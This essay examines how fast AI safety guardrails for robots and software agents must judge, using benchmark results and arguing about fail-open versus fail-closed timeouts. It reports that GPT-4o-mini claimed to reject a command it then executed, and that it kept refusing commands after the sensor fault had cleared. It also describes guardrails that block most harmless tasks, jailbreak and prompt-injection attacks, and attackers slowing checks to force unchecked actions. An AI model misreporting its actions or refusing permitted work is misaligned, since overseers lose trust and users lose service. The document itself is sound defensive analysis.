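t_detect + t_judge + t_react < t_harm

This is the condition for the fault tolerant time interval in cars, except that t_harm runs from the moment the danger arises and the check also needs a time t_judge to reach a verdict. t_detect is the time until the check has something to judge, such as a camera image or a finished plan, and t_react is the time the machine needs to carry out the verdict. Suppose a robot arm begins to push a pan off a stove, and the pan will tip in 2 seconds. If the camera takes 0.1 seconds and the arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop, 1.6 seconds remain for the judgement. A guardrail that takes 0.6 seconds prevents the accident, but one that takes 8 seconds is too slow. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists this time pressure among the ways robots differ from chatbots.

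### Blocking, concurrent and precompiled checks

A blocking check always finishes before the action it checks, because it holds the action back until the verdict arrives. This prevents forbidden actions from doing harm, but the delay can itself cause harm if the action has a deadline. For example, a blocking check on a brake command has to leave enough time for braking.

A concurrent check runs while the action is already under way. It adds no delay if the action is safe, but it has to satisfy the inequality above. It could save the pan, but it could not keep a confidential email from leaking, because the harm occurs the moment the message leaves. A mail program that holds every message for 30 seconds before sending it raises t_harm from zero to 30 seconds, giving a concurrent check time to work. Sinha and colleagues' drone gains time in a similar way when it slows down to keep its landing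 places within reach.

A precompiled check does the slow judging before the task starts and reduces the result to rules. During the task, a simple program applies the rules in milliseconds or less. Like the conditions in Qiu and Schotten's forecasts, the rules cover only dangers that someone thought of beforehand.

### How fast and how accurate robot guardrails are

In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six guardrails on the same simulated household robot, which used GPT-4o to plan its actions. They gave the robot 300 harmless instructions and 300 dangerous ones that could lead to harms such as fires, electric shocks or poisoning. They disguised the dangerous instructions with five jailbreak methods, ways of wording a request so that a model does what it would otherwise refuse. The times below are the delays each guardrail added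 to a harmless task, excluding the robot's own planning and movement.

| Guardrail | How it judges | Time per task | Dangerous instructions it never stopped | Harm carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 47.7% |
| AgentSpec | fixed rules, tested at every action | 0.00 s | 80.5% | 35.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | one model call, on the instruction | 0.12–0.60 s | 40.0% | 20.1% |
| EMBGuard | one model call, on the plan | 0.12–0.60 s | 38.0% | 19.6% |
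| RoboGuard | rules that a model adapts to the scene | 7.6 s | 82.1% | 23.9% |
| MADRA | a debate among several models | 9.7 s | 22.1% | 13.4% |
| RoboSafe | a model reasons about every action | 22.8 s | 7.2% | 5.8% |

(The range of 0.12 to 0.60 seconds covers all the versions of Llama Guard and EMBGuard that the researchers tried. The detection figures are for the versions that read only text.)

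RoboSafe, the slowest guardrail, missed the fewest dangerous instructions, blocking 93% of them. But it also blocked 91% of the harmless ones, so it hardly distinguished between the two. Refusing every instruction would have blocked all the dangerous ones without taking any time to check. Llama Guard blocked 60% of the dangerous instructions and under 3% of the harmless ones, which is much better evidence that it can tell them apart.

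RoboGuard took 7.6 seconds and still missed slightly more dangers than the fixed rules did. Wang and colleagues think it prevented some harm anyway, because it makes the robot plan again after an objection. Long deliberation doesn't guarantee a good verdict, so a designer has to look at both false alarms and missed dangers before accepting the delay.

Each time is the total for a whole task. If a task had ten actions, RoboSafe would have spent about 2.3 seconds on each. The total for a task that runs to its end is probably higher, since RoboSafe stopped most of the harmless tasks early.

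AgentSpec's rules took no measurable time to check, but AgentSpec often intervened late. When it stopped a dangerous task, the task had already run for 51% to 115% of the time it took without a guardrail. The robot had finished planning and carried out part of the plan before it reached an action that broke a rule. Llama Guard, which read only the instruction, intervened after 2% to 6% of that time. A guardrail that takes longer to judge can therefore intervene sooner if it can start judging earlier.

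Adding camera images made both single-call guardrails worse at catching danger. Llama Guard missed 54.5% of the dangerous instructions when it was also given the robot's camera view, up from 40.0% without it. Wang and colleagues suspect that a picture of an ordinary kitchen weakens the effect of warning signs in the text. This is a bad sign for checks on physical danger, because much of that danger is visible only in the image.

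All these attacks were in the instruction, so a check could catch them before the robot moved. A blocking check of ten seconds would be acceptable, because starting to tidy ten seconds late harms nobody. Dangers that arise during the task leave less time for a check.

### A humanoid with half a second to react

The humanoid tests in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You* measured how models respond to such dangers. Each model received the operator's commands, five safety rules and simulated sensor readings. The 500 ms limit is part of a rule that forbids movement once the camera has disconnected. The table covers five sessions of 100 commands for each model, with the full conversation kept in the prompt.

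| Model | Median time per command | 95th percentile | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.9 s | 8.5 s | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.9 s | 9.9 s | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.4 s | 13.0 s | 19 |
| Qwen3-8B, run locally | 1.26 s | 1.66 s | 156 |

The three cloud models took about 9 to 12 times as long as the window allowed. The paper puts even the fastest model an order of magnitude over the limit, but Qwen3-8B, which needed no network, took only 2.5 times as long as allowed. It was also by far the least reliable model. Latency could get much worse. In an earlier Claude session without prompt caching, which lets a server reuse its work on unchanged text, the median rose from 17.6 seconds in the early turns to 85.0 seconds in the late ones.

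The check may have even less than half a second to finish. The rules limit the robot's speed when a person is within 1 metre and stop it at 0.5 metres. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers the distance between the two limits in about 0.3 seconds.

Some failures would mislead a supervisor who relied on the model's own account. With a person 0.6 m away, GPT-4o-mini wrote that it had rejected a command to move at 50% speed, but executed it. In four of five sessions, it also kept refusing commands for up to eight turns after the camera had reconnected. In an early session, Gemini called the stop function hundreds of times without finishing its reply, which left the robot unresponsive. The researchers then limited every model to 20 tool calls per command. They recommend an external watchdog timer that intervenes when the model gets stuck.

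A short program could have enforced all five rules in milliseconds, since each compares a sensor reading with a threshold. The researchers want to use models for rules that no sensor reading captures, such as not handing someone a tool blade-first, but have not tested any such rules yet. A handover takes several seconds, and the robot can pause before it lets go, so a blocking check might well finish in time.

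### Contracts written before the robot moves

Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) describe a precompiled check called SafeGate in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*. When someone tells the robot to bring hot coffee to their daughter, a language model lists the dangers related to the task, the surroundings and the person being served. It also lists what it does not know, such as the daughter's age. The system matches each danger to a template that people wrote beforehand, and a fixed program then decides what to do. The program rejects the command if it finds a severe danger that nothing can prevent, asks a question if important information is missing, and asks for a new template if none fits a danger. Otherwise it authorises the task.

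An authorised task gets a contract with three kinds of condition. Invariants must be true throughout, guards must be true before a particular action, and abort conditions end the task. For the coffee, an invariant might require the cup to stay upright, a guard might require a lid before the robot drives off, and an abort condition might end the task if a small child comes within a metre. A planner writes a plan, and a program steps through it to check whether any predicted state would break the contract. If repeated repairs to the plan fail, the system rejects the task even though it was authorised. While the robot works, a monitor tests the conditions before and after each action.

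In a test of the authorisation step, SafeGate authorised none of 100 dangerous commands and 77 of 83 safe ones. GPT-4o, asked directly, also authorised none of the dangerous commands, but only 43 of the safe ones. RoboGuard authorised 39 of the dangerous commands. A result of none in 100 is compatible with a true rate of authorising dangerous commands of up to about 3%. Obi and colleagues report no running times, but the language model runs before the robot moves, when a delay of a few seconds rarely matters.

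The monitor also has a timing problem, because it tests the conditions only between actions. If "drive to the living room" is one action and takes 20 seconds, the monitor can't detect a child who runs up after 5 seconds until the action ends 15 seconds later. To protect the child, the robot would have to test the same conditions in every cycle of its control loop. This is possible for simple conditions such as a distance, but a condition like "the cup contains no harmful liquid" can be tested that often only if a sensor or a model can establish it again quickly.

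### Checking each action of a software agent

A software agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that do things such as send a message, change a file or make a payment. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to judge each tool call before it runs. On AgentDojo, a test in which attackers hide instructions in text that the agent reads, each check took 0.6 seconds on average. A task needed an average of 4.2 checks, which took 2.5 seconds in total. This was 7.2% of the task's duration, which implies that a task took about 35 seconds.

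StepGuard cut the share of successful attacks from 25.1% to 1.2%, and the agent completed about as many harmless tasks as before. Two slower guardrails, at 0.9 seconds a call, stopped fewer attacks, letting through 6.2% and 18.1%. StepGuard did less well on AgentHarm, which includes requests from users who want to do harm. It reduced the score for harmful behaviour from 22.8 to 3.4, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks, down from 70.9% to 52.8%.

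A verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" does not suit an action whose rightness depends on what the user wants. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *Safety Sentry*, therefore trained a guardrail to choose between executing an action, refusing it and asking the user. If refusal is not the most probable choice, the guardrail executes the action only when

p_E / (p_E + p_A) ≥ τ

where p_E and p_A are the probabilities it gives to executing and asking. The developer sets the threshold τ, and a higher value means more questions. The value that best balanced needless questions against missing ones was 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system.

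Safety Sentry chose correctly in 91% of test cases. It took 1.57 seconds per step, while the agent took 3.75. Llama Guard 3 took 0.15 seconds on the same hardware, but it gave a verdict without a reason or a question for the user. The 1.57 seconds do not include the user's reply. About a third of the test cases called for a question, and a person may take minutes or hours to answer. Chen and colleagues warn that people who receive too many questions start approving everything.

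Uber's guardrail for customer-facing agents is much faster. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a blocking check on the user's request and another on the agent's final reply. Each check outputs a single token, "allow" or "block", so n is 1 in the earlier latency formula and nearly all the time goes into reading the prompt. About 93% of the prompt is the same every time, and the server reuses its stored work on that part. On one accelerator, the median check took 19 to 25 ms and the 90th percentile stayed near 60 ms, but the 99th percentile passed 100 ms at 30 requests per second. These figures exclude network time.

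The guardrail refuses prompts above a length limit without reading them. This affects 2.1% of traffic and keeps long prompts from slowing the rest. Uber reports that in production the guardrail wrongly blocks less than 1% of requests and replies and wrongly allows less than 2%. It does not check what the agent does between the request and the reply.

### Checking only the final reply

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, defends waiting until just before the agent's reply to run the check. Long tasks can involve hundreds of consecutive tool calls, and the time spent checking after each would add up. Most agent frameworks let developers intervene just before the reply, but they differ in where else they allow it. A check at the end also covers the whole task, so it can detect a danger that no single step reveals.

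The final check therefore does not need to be fast. The larger of the two models tested writes 377 to 493 tokens per verdict. At the reported speeds, the latency formula gives about 8 to 10.5 seconds per verdict.

| Guardrail | What it checks | Tokens per verdict | Time per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona Guardrail | request, final reply | 1 | 0.02 s (median) |
| Llama Guard 3 | each tool call | 3 | 0.15 s |
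| StepGuard | each tool call | 196 | 0.60 s |
| Safety Sentry | each tool call | 78 | 1.57 s |
| AgentDoG 1.5, larger model | final reply with the whole task | 377–493 | 8–10.5 s |

The hardware differs between rows, so the table shows orders of magnitude only.

At 0.6 seconds each, StepGuard's checks on about 13 to 18 tool calls would together take as long as one of these verdicts. Over a hundred calls, they would add a minute. But each call also makes the task longer, so the checks' share of the time would stay near 7% if the steps took about as long as in AgentDojo. The objection that the delays add up is therefore weaker than it sounds, at least for a guardrail this fast.

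The greater weakness of a final check is that it may come after the harm is done. The laboratory kept only 35 cases from one collection of attacks because many of the others did their damage before the reply. In those 35, the larger model reduced unsafe replies from 33 to 15. Another of the laboratory's tests counts a reply as unsafe if it reports that a harmful financial transaction is complete. A guardrail can improve its score by withholding that reply, but if the agent has actually sent the money, the customer still loses it and isn't told.

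A final check works for harm in the reply itself, such as a leaked password. For payments and deletions, the check has to come before the tool call. A developer could combine the two, using the quick check only before tool calls that nobody can undo.

### The same 0.6 seconds in two loops

One StepGuard check takes 0.6 seconds, which is under 2% of a 35-second task for the agent on AgentDojo. A robot arm that receives 50 commands a second would receive 30 in that time. If each command had to wait for its own check, the arm would receive only 1.6 commands a second.

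A designer could have the guardrail check a whole second of movement at a time, checking the next second while the arm carries out the current one. The guardrail would then keep up, but every movement would start from an observation 0.6 seconds older than before. The cube on the conveyor belt in the earlier example would move another 18 cm in that time.

The software agent can usually wait because its surroundings hold still. A file does not drift out of reach while a guardrail considers whether to delete it. When the developer lets the agent carry on during the check, however, the agent too has something like a braking distance. Before it comes to a halt, it completes about

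(t_judge + t_stop) / t_step

further actions, where t_stop is the time from the verdict until the agent has really stopped and t_step is the time per action. Suppose an agent acts every 3.75 seconds, the verdict takes 8.8 seconds and a stop order needs another 30 seconds to reach the server and take effect. The agent completes ten more actions. With fifty agents working in parallel, it would be about five hundred. A faster guardrail would help little here, because most of the delay comes after the verdict.

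### Which of an agent's deadlines are real

Many of the time limits on these checks are meant to keep applications fast. Uber bases its 100 ms limit on how much of an application's response time a check can use before customers notice. The case for checking only the final reply also rests partly on user experience. Both are sensible commercial aims, but a customer who waits two more seconds for a ride-booking assistant is not harmed.

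A developer can tell the two apart by asking what would happen if the check took ten times as long. For most irreversible actions, the delay would matter very little. A company can wait ten seconds or ten minutes to delete a database, publish a report or pay a supplier. A wrong decision about these actions also does the most harm, so they can justify the slowest checks. Froger and colleagues' cab scenario has a real deadline, but three minutes is long enough for dozens of StepGuard's checks.

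There is less time for a check during an attack. If an intruder is copying files at 100 megabytes a second, a 10-second check on the command that would cut the connection lets the intruder copy another gigabyte. Some orders on a financial market are urgent too. An order to buy a share that looks cheap has at most a firm deadline, since a late order only misses a profit. An order to sell a position that is losing money by the second may have a hard deadline, if the loss could ruin the company.

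An action's real deadline depends on the situation, not on the type of action. Deleting old log files is usually routine, but it is urgent when a full disk is about to crash a hospital's server. An attacker can exploit this by inventing a deadline, for example in an email that threatens to cut off a service unless the agent pays within five minutes. The guardrail should verify the deadline through a source the attacker does not control before it shortens its check.

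### When the check itself runs out of time

A blocking check needs a time limit, and the designer has to decide what happens when it expires. The system can either block the action (failing closed) or permit it (failing open).

The designer can compare average costs, as in the delivery robot's choice between driving on and stopping. Let p be the probability that the action is dangerous, C the harm it then does, and B the harm of leaving it undone when it was right. The system should block if

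pC > (1 − p)B

Suppose one payment in a hundred is fraudulent, a fraudulent payment costs 10,000 euros, and blocking a legitimate one costs 5 euros in extra work. Allowing a payment costs 100 euros on average and blocking it costs about 5, so the system should block it.

The value of p has to come from cases in which the check timed out, which may be more dangerous than average. The thinking models in Barazandeh and colleagues' tests took longest on the hard decisions, and a guardrail that reasons may too. An attacker could also cause the timeout. If an input slowed StepGuard by the factor of 6.96 that Han and colleagues measured for robots' models, a check would take 4.2 seconds. If the system fails open after 2 seconds, the action would go ahead unchecked, and the attacker would not have needed to deceive the guardrail. This kind of attack is the best reason for failing closed.

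Failing closed also has drawbacks, however. If 5% of checks time out independently, about a fifth of StepGuard's tasks would have at least one blocked action. An attacker who can slow the guardrail can also stop the agent. Users who lose work this way tend to look for a way to turn the guardrail off.

Blocking and permitting can both be the wrong default where inaction is dangerous. Suppose a guardrail checks every command to a car's brakes and motor. If the check on a brake command times out, blocking the command may cause a collision, while permitting a needless stop usually does less harm. A command to accelerate is usually safer to block. A designer can therefore let commands that lead towards the safe state through without a check, and block the rest if their checks time out. Uber's software in Tempe did the reverse when it held back braking while it verified the hazard. A full stop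 may not be safe on a freeway, though, so whether a brake command can skip the check has to depend on the state of the car.

Blocking an action can leave a robot in an unsafe state. Once SafeGate's monitor has halted the robot, it rejects every later action so that no planner can override the halt. If the robot was carrying hot coffee past a child, it stays next to the child with the cup in its gripper and cannot put the cup down. The halt should trigger a trusted routine that ends in a safe state. A walking humanoid also needs such a routine, because it would fall over if it froze mid-step.

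Suppose a software agent finds an intruder encrypting a hospital's files and tries to disconnect the server, but the safety check times out. If the system blocks the action, the intruder goes on encrypting. If it permits the action and the agent was mistaken, the wards lose access to patient records. It would be better to take the smaller step of making the files read-only temporarily, which stops the encryption, keeps the records available and is easy to reverse. As with any fallback, somebody has to prepare and test this step in advance and make sure its running time is known. If no fallback exists, the hospital has to weigh p, B and C before an attack, because nobody will have time to do it during one.

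### Deliberation inside a fast loop

The best argument for putting a reasoning guardrail into a fast loop is that fast rules miss some dangers. AgentSpec's rules failed to stop 80% of the disguised instructions, and a distance sensor cannot recognise a knife held the wrong way round. The need is also growing. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluations in 2026 showed general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5 issuing low-level robot commands directly. Earlier systems left those commands to a planner or controller whose behaviour engineers could analyse. If the danger now arises in individual commands, a check on the instruction alone comes too early to detect it. Models are also getting faster, and a median latency of 20 ms would already fit into the delivery robot's 100 ms cycle.

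However, that speed came from leaving out the reasoning. Uber's guardrail also reuses most of its prompt, whereas a camera image is new in every cycle. Under load, its 99th-percentile latency reached 104 ms, so one check in a hundred would miss the robot's cycle even before the vision program ran. A guardrail that generates a few hundred reasoning tokens would have to become much faster to finish within the cycle.

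Frequent checks also produce more errors. A guardrail that wrongly blocks 1% of inputs is a minor nuisance when it checks one request a minute. At ten checks a second, it would stop the robot about once every ten seconds. At 50 checks a second, even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means 180 false alarms an hour. Consecutive images look alike, so the errors would come in clusters and cause fewer separate stops. But a missed danger would also stay missed for many cycles in a row, so running the same model more often doesn't make up for poor accuracy.

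The argument against deliberation in the loop is therefore stronger wherever harm can follow within a second or two. As the argument for deliberation shows, somebody has to make the judgement, but most of the evidence suggests making it earlier, either when the command comes in, when the plan is ready, or during a pause before the robot lets go of the knife. The fast loop can then enforce the result. Neither kind of check will catch a danger that nobody foresaw, that only reasoning could recognise, and that does its harm within a second. A designer can make such dangers rarer or less harmful by limiting the robot's speed, its force and the objects it may handle, since these limits don't depend on a check finishing in time.
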